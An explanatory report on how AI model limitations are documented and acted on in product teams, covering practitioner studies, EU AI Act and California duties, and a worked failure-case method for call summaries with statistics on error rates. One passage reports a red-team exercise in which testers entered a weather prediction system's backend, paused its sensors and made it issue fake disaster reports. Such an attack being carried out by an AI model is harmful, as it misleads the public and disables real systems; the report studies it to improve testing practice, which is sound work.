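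The analysts had trouble with the basics, while the designers in the 2023 study understood the text but struggled to apply it. Both the readers and the documents probably explain the difference. Most of the designers already worked on AI products, and their note was a prose description with no details of the algorithm or the test scores. The analysts had a real card from Hugging Face with all its jargon. Clear writing solves the analysts' trouble with the basics, but the remark about unintended uses suggests that they then struggle to apply what they read, as the designers did.

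### What designers and engineers show each other

Some teams manage without a good document. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners at 14 organisations about how designers and engineers work together on AI products. In ordinary software, a designer finds out what users need and specifies how the product should behave, and an engineer builds it. Neither has to know much about the other's work, which saves everyone time.

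Designers can specify how a simple to-do list will behave. This is harder if the list has to create tasks automatically from a user's emails, because what the user sees then depends on the training data and the model's mistakes. A designer can't ensure, for example, that the model will never miss a deadline in an email. One manager in the study argued that designers now need to understand the failure cases, probabilities and confidence scores. In practice, designers often received a finished model and had to find a place for it. One AI team gave a designer a set of categories for media content and asked where to put them on the screen, but the designer found that the categories meant little to users.

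The teams that worked well together broke the usual rule and showed each other unfinished, detailed material. Subramonyam and colleagues call this material "leaky abstractions". In software, an abstraction is a simplified view that hides how something works, and a leaky one lets some of the details through. Engineers gave designers spreadsheets of raw model outputs, added notes to screen sketches describing what the model would return, and shared rough prototypes before a proper interface existed. Designers gave engineers storyboards and videos of user tests.

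A designer on one product had asked for a model that recognised ten facial expressions. Testing showed that the model would never recognise three of them well but would work well on two that weren't on the list, so the engineer could suggest a swap. A limitation document written at the end of the project might have recorded the three weak expressions when the designer could no longer do much about them. The call-summary team could do something similar with a spreadsheet of 50 transcripts and their summaries. A designer who has listened to calls might notice that a summary leaves out a refusal, where an engineer would think the summary was good.

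There is also some evidence that hands-on work with AI helps designers talk to engineers. Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, gave 27 designers and user researchers a simple Google tool for training image classifiers. Only seven had designed with AI before. Using the tool gave them more common ground with technical colleagues, although they still struggled to explain some ideas. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in knowledge and partly to differences in how the two professions judge an AI system's success. For example, the summary with the missing refusal might score as mostly right on sentence selection, while a designer would consider it a failure.

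The evidence that sharing more detail improves conversations is stronger than the evidence that it improves products. Subramonyam and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts and didn't measure whether teams that shared more detail shipped fewer failures. The method also needs engineers who are available. A manager at a small firm that used another company's AI service said designers read the raw output files and made up their own labels for users. And because people invent these materials for one problem in one project, the spreadsheet of transcripts may be impossible to find a year later. A transparency note is easy to find but contains no call transcripts.

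### Newer evidence from developers and users

Software developers are also unhappy with the documents, which suggests that a lack of technical knowledge is not readers' main problem. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on models trained by others. The researchers analysed interviews with 16 developers, then surveyed 86 practitioners, who rated their agreement with a list of challenges from 1 to 5. No challenge scored higher than poor documentation, meaning missing or incomplete records of how a model or dataset might fail, which averaged 4.26.

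The study is good evidence that developers consider the documents inadequate, but not that this is their worst problem. A shortage of staff also scored 4.26, and ten of the 11 challenges averaged at least 4, so respondents agreed with almost everything on the list. Only four of the 16 interviewees had brought up poor documentation.

One interviewee complained that the public test results for a model often covered different tasks and subjects from the ones that mattered to the project. The designers had the same problem, but this interviewee had the technical background to understand the results. Half of the interviewees relied at least partly on other companies to have prevented failures, and one said that with a model from Meta "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

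Between about 24% and 34% of the surveyed practitioners, depending on the type of risk, also gave writing documentation low priority, making it one of the least common practices in the survey. Collecting feedback from users about failures was the least common of all. A designer who relies on these developers may therefore get little documentation, written by people who haven't heard much from users.

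A larger survey, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), compares builders with the people who use AI tools. The researchers questioned 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026, mostly through a paid survey panel and their own contacts.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Say current practices reflect their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
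| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

End-users and builders considered information about AI systems about equally important, but builders thought more of it was available. On average, end-users reported that their AI tool provided 47% of the 13 features in the survey, such as sources, privacy information and public documentation, while builders reported 65%. The groups may have had different tools in mind, because the question was about whichever tool each person had used last or used regularly. Builders also probably know better where to find the information.

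The 53% covers all the builders, both product staff and technical developers, and Smith and colleagues don't report separate figures for the two groups. Judging by the earlier studies, designers and product managers are probably less satisfied than engineers, in which case the combined figure overstates their satisfaction. Even in the combined group, almost half gave a less favourable answer than "very well".

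The survey also suggests that people are more interested in limitations when a situation is closer to their own role. Respondents ranked the kinds of information they would find most useful in two imagined situations, first asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and then one closer to their role. The share of builders who put limits on what the system should be used for in their top three rose from 15% for the north pole question to 38% when they had to choose a model for a chatbot that answers customers. Among end-users, it rose from 12% to 44% when the question was about a headache that had lasted more than four hours. Although the situations were imagined, the pattern is plausible. A product manager has much more reason to read about conversations when the team is deciding whether agents will see the transcript than in the week a model comes out.

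### What carries over to sales and support

These studies cover designers, user researchers, product managers, analysts, developers and people who use AI tools, but none looked at sales or support staff as a group. Any conclusions about sales or support staff are therefore inferences, some much safer than others.

User-facing teams almost certainly also struggle to apply general statements to particular cases. A support worker helping a customer who is angry about receiving an unwanted phone needs to know whether the summary could have caused the order. The phrase "lower accuracy" makes that a little more likely, but the worker still doesn't know what to look for in the transcript.

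User-facing teams would probably also find the standard documents harder to read than the designers did. The analysts who couldn't explain a model from its card all used such models at work, since Crisan and colleagues excluded people who never did. Sales staff without that experience are unlikely to do better with the same card. The survey of end-users also supports this if support workers are more like end-users than like builders, but nobody has checked whether they are.

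The four goals apply less clearly to support and sales staff. They don't usually design screens, so they have little use for a product that changes with the length of a call. But they do explain the product to customers, and they can argue with the product team on customers' behalf. They may also have goals that no designer mentioned, such as finding something to tell a customer who is on the phone.

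The preference for asking a data scientist is the hardest finding to apply to support teams. It can work for a few designers, but hardly for a call centre with 500 agents. However, support staff regularly see real failures, including the customer, the input and the consequence, which the designers in the 2023 study did not. They may need less help imagining what could go wrong and more help finding out whether others have seen the same mistake and how often it happens.

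A small experiment could test some of this. Researchers could give two groups of support workers the warning about conversations and three recorded calls with their summaries, then ask what they would check and what they would tell each customer. The second group would also get one example of a missing refusal. If that group caught more of the bad summaries, that would be direct evidence that an example helps support staff use the warning.

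## Why organisations record problems without acting on them

Suppose someone on the call-summary team does read the warning about conversations, tests the model on 2,000 calls and finds ten summaries that turn a refusal into an order. The result goes into a spreadsheet, and the feature ships unchanged. Interviews with people who build AI products suggest that this is common. It happens partly because tests often show that something is wrong without showing what to change. Companies also reward people for shipping, test late and worry that a written record could harm them.

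### Results without a next step

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) named the problem in *Results-Actionability Gap*. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each, including researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and two people in marketing. Their organisations ranged from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Most participants built products on language models that other companies had trained. One worked on a system that turns medical conversations into reports, where a single wrong word can invalidate the rest of the text.

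Seventeen of the 19 participants described collecting results about their product and then struggling to turn them into improvements, a problem called the "results-actionability gap". Participants also had trouble agreeing on what to test, defining a good result, choosing a method and finding the staff and hardware, but only 10 to 13 people reported each of these. The count of 17 shows how widespread the gap was in this group, but not how serious it was, because a team that lost a week would count the same as one that gave up.

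One reason is that the results are ambiguous. A team tested a chatbot with a range of users, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted that they had to act, but the problem could have come from the tone of the chatbot's instructions, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation. Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is a failure at all. A researcher on a voice assistant for cars described an odd response that engineers called a bug but that delighted the user. Ratings can be even less informative. A participant in legal research saw little use in a thumbs-down, because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which.

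The other cause is that even a specific result can be hard to trace to its source. A typical product has a prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each request), a retrieval step that searches a store of documents and passes the best matches to the model, and the model itself, with settings such as how much randomness to allow. Any one of these could be at fault, or several together. One participant described a problem caused by a combination of six things, which took a separate set of tests to find. Another pointed out that if a product scores 4.6 out of ten and you don't know why, you can't do much to improve it.

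The refusal could be missing from the summary for at least four reasons. The speech recogniser may have dropped the words "No, leave it". The length limit in the prompt may be too short to fit them. If the product looks up the customer's history, the retrieval step may have added an earlier call in which she did order a phone. Or the model may have received everything it needed and still got it wrong. Each cause needs a different fix. A tester who keeps the transcript with every bad summary can rule out the speech recogniser in a minute, which is impossible with only the average score.

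### A groundedness score of 0.5

A researcher at a large maker of case management software described the clearest example, a meeting the researcher had called to decide what the company should measure. The designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something different. The group settled on groundedness, which is whether the documents provided by the customer support an answer. Product managers could understand it, and it was the option people "were rejecting the least".

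The researcher then asked what they would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer anyone gave was "we'll monitor for trends". When the researcher asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

Part of the trouble is that a score of 0.5 describes a failure poorly. Depending on how the team calculates it, every answer could be half invented, or half the answers could be entirely invented and the rest fine, and a user would notice the difference. The team could find out more by giving the model the right document by hand. If its answers then stick to the document, the retrieval step is probably at fault, and if they don't, the problem is probably in the prompt or the model.

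Nobody had decided whether customers should have the product, and better diagnosis wouldn't have helped, because you can make that decision without knowing which component caused a score of 0.5. There seem to be two problems here, though van der Maden and colleagues treat them as one gap. Some teams don't know what to change, and better diagnosis should help them. In other teams, nobody will commit to changing anything. A data scientist in the study had seen colleagues respond to late findings with "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Those teams need a person with enough authority to set a limit before the score comes in.

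An older experiment also suggests that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills. Winecoff and Bogen describe it in their 2024 review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. Karen Boyd gave 23 practitioners a dataset and a scenario, and gave some of them documentation of the data as well. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical issues without prompting, but people in both groups had difficulty coming up with a plan.

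### What the more successful teams did

Van der Maden and colleagues draw their advice from the teams that coped better and from related research. They recommend planning the tests while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how anyone would detect it and what they could adjust. The data scientist who had heard "Nope!" used a stricter version, in which the team starts from the outcomes it wants to avoid, derives requirements from them and ties every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product doesn't meet. A good requirement for the call-summary team would be "The summary must not report an order that the customer refused", which is much easier to act on than an accuracy score.

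They also recommend keeping notes throughout. Teams kept shared logs, met for half an hour a week to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an output was wrong instead of just marking it wrong. The team behind the medical reports said keeping this material had saved them weeks. Teams with a bad result should change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record the change, when they made it, the result and whether they kept it.

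This advice is sensible, but it is based on participants' accounts of their own work, and nobody has measured whether teams that follow it ship fewer failures. The teams also didn't divide neatly into good and bad examples. For example, the participant whose saved prompts illustrate good note-taking also said it was sometimes easier to redo the whole thing.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a problem that has two causes. Suppose the speech recogniser drops short replies, such as a refusal, and the prompt doesn't allow for them either. The refusal will still be missing if only one of these is fixed. A team that reverses every change that doesn't help would try each fix separately, reverse it, and conclude that neither cause mattered.

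The advice is least useful to a team that has no plan for a result of 0.5. Another participant wanted a rule of the form "if outcome X then we take action Z", which would help such a team more. For example, the call-summary team could agree before testing that if more than one refusal in 500 goes wrong, agents will see the end of the transcript as well as the summary. Somebody would still have to enforce the rule in launch week.

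### Who writes and who benefits

Only six of the 19 participants described documenting their methods for later use. The usual explanation is that documentation takes the writer's time and mostly benefits someone else. Winecoff and Bogen make a similar argument, and add that companies rarely reward the work unless a regulator or client asks for it. Under time pressure, writers copy text from earlier projects, leave questions unanswered and record what is useful to themselves.

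Some of their evidence comes from *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022), so the two works aren't independent evidence. Chang and Custis work for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. They interviewed 24 practitioners, 14 of them data scientists or machine learning engineers. One, who led documentation at a large company, said practitioners get "very little benefit" from model cards because they already have the information in their heads. Others said documentation work didn't count towards promotion. A startup's technology chief couldn't justify a risk manager to the board, which would rather have another data scientist or more features.

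All 24 participants had jobs that already involved documentation, so people elsewhere probably care about it less. But even in this group, writers and readers weren't always different people. One engineer said that going back over earlier work had become extremely important and saved the team a lot of time. Writers sometimes need their own documents six months later, and a company might persuade more of them to document their work by pointing this out than by appealing to the needs of a designer they've never met.

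The burden of documentation also grows with the size of the company. Partnership on AI ran documentation trials at three organisations: Intuit, which makes financial software; Biologit, a drug-safety startup; and the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Tanjaya's *Documentation for Better Transparency* reports that participants at all three often chose upkeep from a list of nine challenges, and rated the time required as high and the money required as low. Intuit's team also had trouble getting information from the people responsible for each model and fitting the work into existing tools. Chang and Custis heard of a worse case, in which the only person who understood a model had left the company.

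At Intuit, the team that handles responsible AI and legal questions wanted a combined view of the documentation for all the models. That would suit a lawyer who has to know which products use AI, but it could easily leave out how a particular feature fails, which the feature's designer needs to know. Intuit hoped to automate much of the work, which makes sense for facts that software can extract from a model's code. But software can't determine from the code that a support agent will read a summary as an order, so automation makes the lawyer's document easier to produce but leaves most of the work on the designer's.

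Chang and Custis report that companies can encourage documentation by making it a condition of the review before launch or an ordinary task in the project plan. One engineer found finishing such a task rewarding in itself. Chang and Custis also suggest that readers do some of the writing. Product managers could set the structure, sales specialists could check that outsiders can follow it, and content designers could reword the questions that engineers have to answer. Involving readers seems the better idea for failure cases, because a launch requirement ensures that a document exists, but a salesperson who has helped to write it will also know what is in it.

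Rewards may matter less for documentation than this explanation implies. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management about their use of generative AI. About 31% said they used approaches to transparency such as documenting datasets or models. Most practices in the survey were more common among people whose employers offered clear incentives for responsible AI, but for transparency the difference could have been due to chance. The survey had only one broad question about incentives, so this doesn't refute the engineers who said that nobody promotes them for writing, but it suggests that a bonus for model cards might have less effect than hoped.

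### Findings that arrive after the product is finished

A company can also make its findings hard to use by looking for them too late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming on generative AI or work closely with it. Eleven said red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four mentioned that it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means rework and delay, so managers have a reason to hope red teaming doesn't produce one.

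One tester's team got into the backend of a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The team had also made the system produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first found entertaining enough to use for promotion on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. They wanted the "blue team", the colleagues defending the system, to win. The testers had found a flaw in the architecture that the defenders could not repair. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win because it would save trouble later.

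The testers often lacked the standing to argue. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and junior testers may not hear all of a manager's reasons for rejecting a finding. Some of what they described, such as testing against government lists of sensitive words, is specific to China. Resistance to late findings probably occurs elsewhere too, since the colleagues who said "Nope!" in the other study behaved in much the same way.

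Ren and colleagues want companies to test throughout development, including by studying users. The call-summary team could have tried the summariser on old transcripts months before the screen for displaying the results existed. But nobody can observe how agents use the summaries until agents have them, and the speech recogniser and the summariser can produce errors together that neither produces alone. Some problems will therefore always be found late. Two weeks before launch, it is too late to retrain the model, but adding the last few lines of the transcript to the screen might take two days. A tester who suggests a quick fix when reporting a problem probably has a much better chance of getting the company to act.

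Colleagues tend to see product managers as the right people to make that decision, which seems reasonable. Smith, Luka and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, and some, mainly at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use. One said they trusted that "my colleagues have already approved this". Another said that promotions depend on shipping. If the model team thinks the product manager will read its warning, and the product manager thinks the model team would have stopped anything serious, the summaries can go out unchanged even though both behaved reasonably.

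In the survey, the odds that a respondent had done adversarial testing or red teaming were about 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 3% of respondents without a policy had done such tests, 14 times the odds would mean that about 30% of those with one had, or roughly ten times as many. Companies that write policies may already employ more people who test, so writing one might not increase testing as much elsewhere.

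### What the law requires in December 2026

Chang and Custis found that companies had little motivation to document unless a regulation or a customer forced them, so it matters what regulations require. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, the most relevant regulation, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy it. The instructions must include the system's level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, so they must include a limitation such as "less accurate on conversations".

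No company has to comply with this article yet, because the AI Omnibus amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses with a new deadline and warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date for AI in products already covered by safety law.

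| Duty | Who writes | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems (EU) | The system's provider | Organisations that deploy it | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for high-risk AI in regulated products (EU) | The system's provider | Organisations that deploy it | 2 August 2028 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (EU) | The model's provider | Companies that build on it; regulators on request | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
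| Transparency report on frontier models (California) | The model's developer | The public | 1 January 2026 |

Call summaries for a phone shop probably aren't high-risk. They could become so if managers used them to judge the agents' performance, because the Act lists monitoring workers as a high-risk use.

The duty for general-purpose models is more likely to affect the call-summary team, and it already applies. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list of contents includes the model's intended tasks and maximum input size, but not error rates for different kinds of text. Models under a free and open-source licence, including many on Hugging Face, are mostly exempt. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives a larger part in enforcement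 to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The biggest companies must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the Act doesn't require any developer to mention phone calls.

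These duties mostly concern what a company tells other companies, the public or regulators. None requires it to show the document to its own designers or support staff.

### Whether compliance makes documents useless

People who work on documentation sometimes suspect that documents written for a regulator are unusable by colleagues. Winecoff and Bogen made a similar prediction in 2024 about the AI Act. They expected its technical documentation to help policymakers but probably to lack the practical details that companies need to integrate a system. They offer no study to support this.

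The text of the Act only partly supports this. The minimum list for general-purpose models looks like a form for engineers, with entries for architecture and file formats. But Article 13 requires instructions for high-risk systems to be clear and comprehensible to the people who deploy them. A provider that took this requirement seriously would produce something closer to a good transparency note than to a legal filing.

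Practice may well fall short of the text. Ren and colleagues interviewed an expert who had received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and written prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Such a test produces a tidy record but misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed term. Another interviewee, an engineer at an online shop, said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because that was enough to avoid regulators' attention, while being the safest would make the customer experience worse. A company with that aim would document what the regulator checks and little else.

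As a counterexample, one product manager in the American interviews described an internal tool in which teams record where their data came from and on what terms. Compliance and accounting staff can look up the answers, but the manager considered it more of a tool for product managers. It probably works for both groups because a question such as "May we use this data?" has the same answer for everyone. By contrast, an auditor is unlikely to ask, "What will an agent do with this summary?"

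So the claim is plausible for failures in use but weak for basic facts about data and models. Nobody seems to have compared what the same team does with a document written for a regulator and with one written for colleagues. The claim can't be properly tested on the EU's instructions for use until companies start writing them.

Without a compliance requirement, companies would often write no document at all. If the call-summary team's supplier writes down a weakness only because a law requires it, the team is still better off than with a blank template. But it would be a mistake to assume that the document gives the people who design the screen what they need.

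### The fear of written evidence

Some people hesitate to write failures down because the record could hurt the company later. Winecoff and Bogen report a concern that documented harms could create a legal or public relations risk if outsiders obtained the documents. Their source is a workshop that the Center for Democracy & Technology held in June 2024. The workshop is good evidence that some practitioners have this fear, but it doesn't show how many do or how often it stops them from writing. Winecoff and Bogen cite no example in that passage of a model card or test report that ended up in court.

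Other studies describe related worries, though none shows that lawyers are telling teams to leave failures out of their documents. Chang and Custis found that organisations were reluctant to disclose how their models work, mostly to protect trade secrets. The interviews in China suggest that companies prefer to avoid regulators' attention, whereas academic testers reported their findings to regulators directly. Some of the IBM developers in the FactSheet study were uneasy about recording unflattering facts.

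The danger is real, because in an American lawsuit each side can generally demand relevant internal documents from the other. If a customer sues over an unwanted phone, a spreadsheet dated before launch that lists ten reversed refusals would greatly help the customer's lawyer, and it could help journalists too.

But keeping the failures out of a formal document doesn't remove the evidence. The test results will still be on somebody's computer, and the engineers will have discussed them in emails and chat messages, which a court can also demand. These messages may look worse than a formal document would, because they are more likely to contain a joke about the bug than the team's reason for accepting it. Asking lawyers to supervise the testing may keep some of it confidential, but it would also tend to keep the results from the designer and the support staff, who have the most use for them.

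Organisations also have positive reasons to record problems. NIST, the US standards agency, which is revising its guidance on AI risk, argues that well-stored documentation lets people retrieve critical information quickly when something goes wrong, and that naming a contact on a document makes it clearer who is responsible. If customers start to complain about unwanted phones, a support manager who can find the failure case and its owner might have a warning on the agents' screens the same afternoon. Without that record, the team has to rediscover the problem while more phones go out.

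On balance, the case for writing problems down looks stronger than the case against, at least for ordinary product failures. It is weaker for a precise recipe for defeating a security measure, because a leak could cause the harm directly and the company has good reason to limit who can read it. The most damaging record is probably the kind the call-summary team has now, which shows a known failure and its measured rate but no sign that anyone responded. If the same spreadsheet also said who had reviewed the result, that agents would see the end of the transcript from launch day, and when the team would test again, it would be much less useful to the customer's lawyer and more useful to the next product team.

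## How a general limitation becomes a tested failure case

A failure case turns a warning such as "lower accuracy on conversations" into something a team can test and act on. To write one, the team picks a situation in its own product where the warning could matter, reproduces the failure there, measures how often it occurs, and records how it will respond.

*Errors + graceful failure*, an undated worksheet from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, is a good basis for writing failure cases. It suggests that the leads of different teams meet for about an hour for an "error audit", in which they collect typical errors that everybody can refer to later. For each error, they add a screenshot or log of what the user sees, and note who the users are and whether the stakes are low or high. They also record the type and source of the error, why the user considers it an error, and how the user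 can get past it.

The worksheet has no field for how often the error happens, or for the rule by which somebody decided that it was one. It has no owner either, and its review dates apply to the team's monitoring in general, not to a single error. Without these additions, a colleague who finds the example a year later can't tell whether it was a common problem or a curiosity, or whether it still occurs. A completed case for the call summaries could look like this, with invented entries and numbers:

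| Field | Origin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | Added | The summariser is less accurate on conversations |
| Users and situation | PAIR | A support agent opens a case after a colleague's call and sees only the summary |
| Example | PAIR | The customer answers an offer with "No, leave it"; the summary contains the offer but not the answer |
| Type and source | PAIR | Neither the agent nor the software notices the error; source unknown |
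| Test conditions | Added | 20 random calls; versions of the model, prompt and speech recogniser |
| Judging rule | Added | Fails if a reader of the summary can't tell what the customer finally decided |
| Rate | Added | 7 of 20, or 35% (95% interval: 18% to 57%) |
| Stakes | PAIR | High |
| Consequence | Added | The agent ships a phone and bills the customer for it |
| Response | PAIR | Show the end of the transcript; agents confirm paid orders with the customer |
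| Owner | Added | The product manager for call summaries, by name |
| Retest | Added | 1 March 2027, and after any change to the model, prompt or recogniser |

The team can complete the failure case without knowing the cause. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a failure, which is observable incorrect behaviour, from a bug, which is its root cause. Finding the bug may take weeks, but a support manager can use the example and the consequence in the meantime.

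### Choosing the situation and the transcripts

The warning about conversations could lead to dozens of test cases, such as a wrong postcode or a summary that confuses the customer with the agent. The team can choose among them by asking what the next agent does after reading a summary. Agents ship orders, issue refunds and close complaints depending on what the customer decided. A summary that omits the decision is therefore a better first test case than one that misspells a name, even if misspelt names are more common.

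A meeting alone may not produce the right list. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two hospital teams that used failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, which is much like the error audit, a group maps a process and lists what could go wrong at each step. Both teams examined how their hospitals used two antibiotics. The study then compared their results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had missed nine of these, seven of which involved doses that patients never received.

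Omissions may be harder to think of than wrong actions because there is nothing to picture. Twenty-two incidents are too few to establish that, but they are a good reason for the call-summary team to read some complaints before the meeting and ask directly what a summary could leave out.

Next the team should collect real transcripts from the product's own speech recogniser to use as inputs, with personal details removed, because dialogues that testers make up are usually too tidy. To estimate a failure rate, it should draw these transcripts at random from recent calls in which the customer made a decision. Testers can also write difficult transcripts, such as one in which a customer refuses, changes her mind and then refuses again, and software can suggest more. These are useful for finding failures but should be left out of the rate, because testers could make it as high as they like by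 writing harder calls.

Calls in which a customer refuses a phone and then spends five minutes asking about her bill deserve particular attention, because the refusal falls in the middle of the conversation, where a summary may be more likely to omit it. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations, each with four to 20 turns. About 30% of the summaries omitted at least one turn, and most of the omitted turns came from the middle of the conversation. The conversations were written chats between people and an AI assistant, summarised by an open model from Meta, so the 30% is not an estimate for phone calls, but it does make the invented 35% look less far-fetched.

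The team then runs each transcript through the whole product, with the same prompt, settings and length limit that agents will get, and keeps every summary.

### A written rule for judging the summaries

Testers can disagree even on a simple-sounding question such as "Does the summary omit the customer's decision?" If a summary reads "Discussed replacement options, customer satisfied", one tester will pass it because it mentions the outcome of the call, and another will fail it because the next agent still doesn't know whether to send a phone.

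The rule for what counts as a failure can change the result more than the choice of model does. Ramnath and colleagues point out that what a summary must include depends entirely on its user. They applied two rules to the same 192 summaries. About 30% failed when a summary only had to acknowledge every turn apart from greetings, and 73% failed when it had to contain every detail. Neither rule suits a support agent, who needs to see the refusal but can do without most of the details.

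A better rule for this case is that the summary fails if someone who has read nothing else can't tell what the customer finally decided about each offer. The team should also specify how to treat a few borderline cases. For example, "I'll think about it" counts as a decision, and a call that breaks off before the customer answers doesn't count at all.

It is hard to write such a rule before seeing some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who graded a model's outputs to build automatic checks for them. The model's task was to extract well-known names from tweets. As they graded, several practitioners added new criteria or reinterpreted old ones. The paper's term for this is "criteria drift". Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper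 nouns. One participant who had set criteria before grading regretted it and recommended looking at 20 examples first.

Some of this drift is learning, and some is probably people getting used to the model's mistakes. The call-summary team can allow the learning and limit the rest by reading 20 old summaries, writing the rule, and then applying it to 20 new ones. If they change the rule while grading, they should regrade all 20 new summaries.

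Borrowing another company's rule may not work. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb checks the notes that a model writes for its support agents. To measure completeness, a judge answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the notes cover the customer's issue, the agent's commitments and the agent's solutions. These questions are sensible, but none is about the customer's decision, so a summary that includes the offer but omits the customer's refusal could get full marks for completeness.

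Airbnb also compared GPT-4o with the majority of human annotations as judges of 522 cases, using an expert auditor's answers as the standard. Both agreed with the auditor 96.5% of the time on whether the notes captured the agent's commitments, but nearly all the notes were fine, so a judge who approved everything would have scored about as well. GPT-4o caught 58% of the commitments that were missing, and the annotators caught 33%. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 4 out of only 12, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o was the better judge and somewhat stronger evidence that both missed a lot.

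More recent models had mixed results in the study by Ramnath and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 83% at detecting missing turns, where guessing would score 50%, but none of the four models scored above about 55% at detecting changed meanings. Current models may well do better, but the team would have to test them on its own calls to find out.

If an AI judge has known error rates, the team can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an old formula from medical screening. Applied to failures, it is

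$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

where sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that the judge flags and specificity is the share of good ones that it passes. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and flags 12% of all summaries. The true rate is then 0.02 divided by 0.70, or about 3%, and roughly four out of five alarms are false. The team gets the two error rates by having people label some of the same summaries. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get the uncertainty below ten percentage points. For a test of 20 or even 100 calls, it is therefore easier for two people to read everything. An AI judge starts to pay off when there are thousands.

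### From seven failures to a monthly estimate

Seven of the 20 summaries fail, which is 35%. Another 20 calls would almost certainly give a different number, so the case should include a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate (0.35), $n$ is the number of calls (20), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 18% to 57%. If the company handles 20,000 calls a month in which a customer makes a decision, roughly 3,600 to 11,300 of the call summaries would omit that decision.

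The formula in most introductory textbooks is simpler and would give 14% to 56%, which is close enough. But it is unreliable when failures are very rare or very common. If none of the 20 summaries had failed, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, which would imply certainty that the failure never happens, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in models' outputs, gives an example at the other extreme, a rate of 100% in 180 trials, where the textbook interval is exactly 100% and Wilson's starts at 97.9%.

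In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the Wilson interval did better. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs. The interval is valid at that size but not very informative, since zero failures in three runs is compatible with any failure rate up to 56%.

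A formula can't correct for a bad sample. If half of the 20 calls came from one agent who always repeats the customer's decision aloud, the team has tested fewer than 20 independent calls, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Running one transcript 20 times has a similar problem, because it shows how consistent the model is on that call but almost nothing about other calls.

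A range of 18% to 57% is wide, but it may be enough for the team to decide whether to ship the feature. If the team wouldn't ship at the low end, where the feature loses the decision in 3,600 calls a month, it wouldn't ship at the high end either. More testing is worthwhile when the two ends would lead to different choices, for example if the team could accept a 5% failure rate and the range ran from 2% to 15%.

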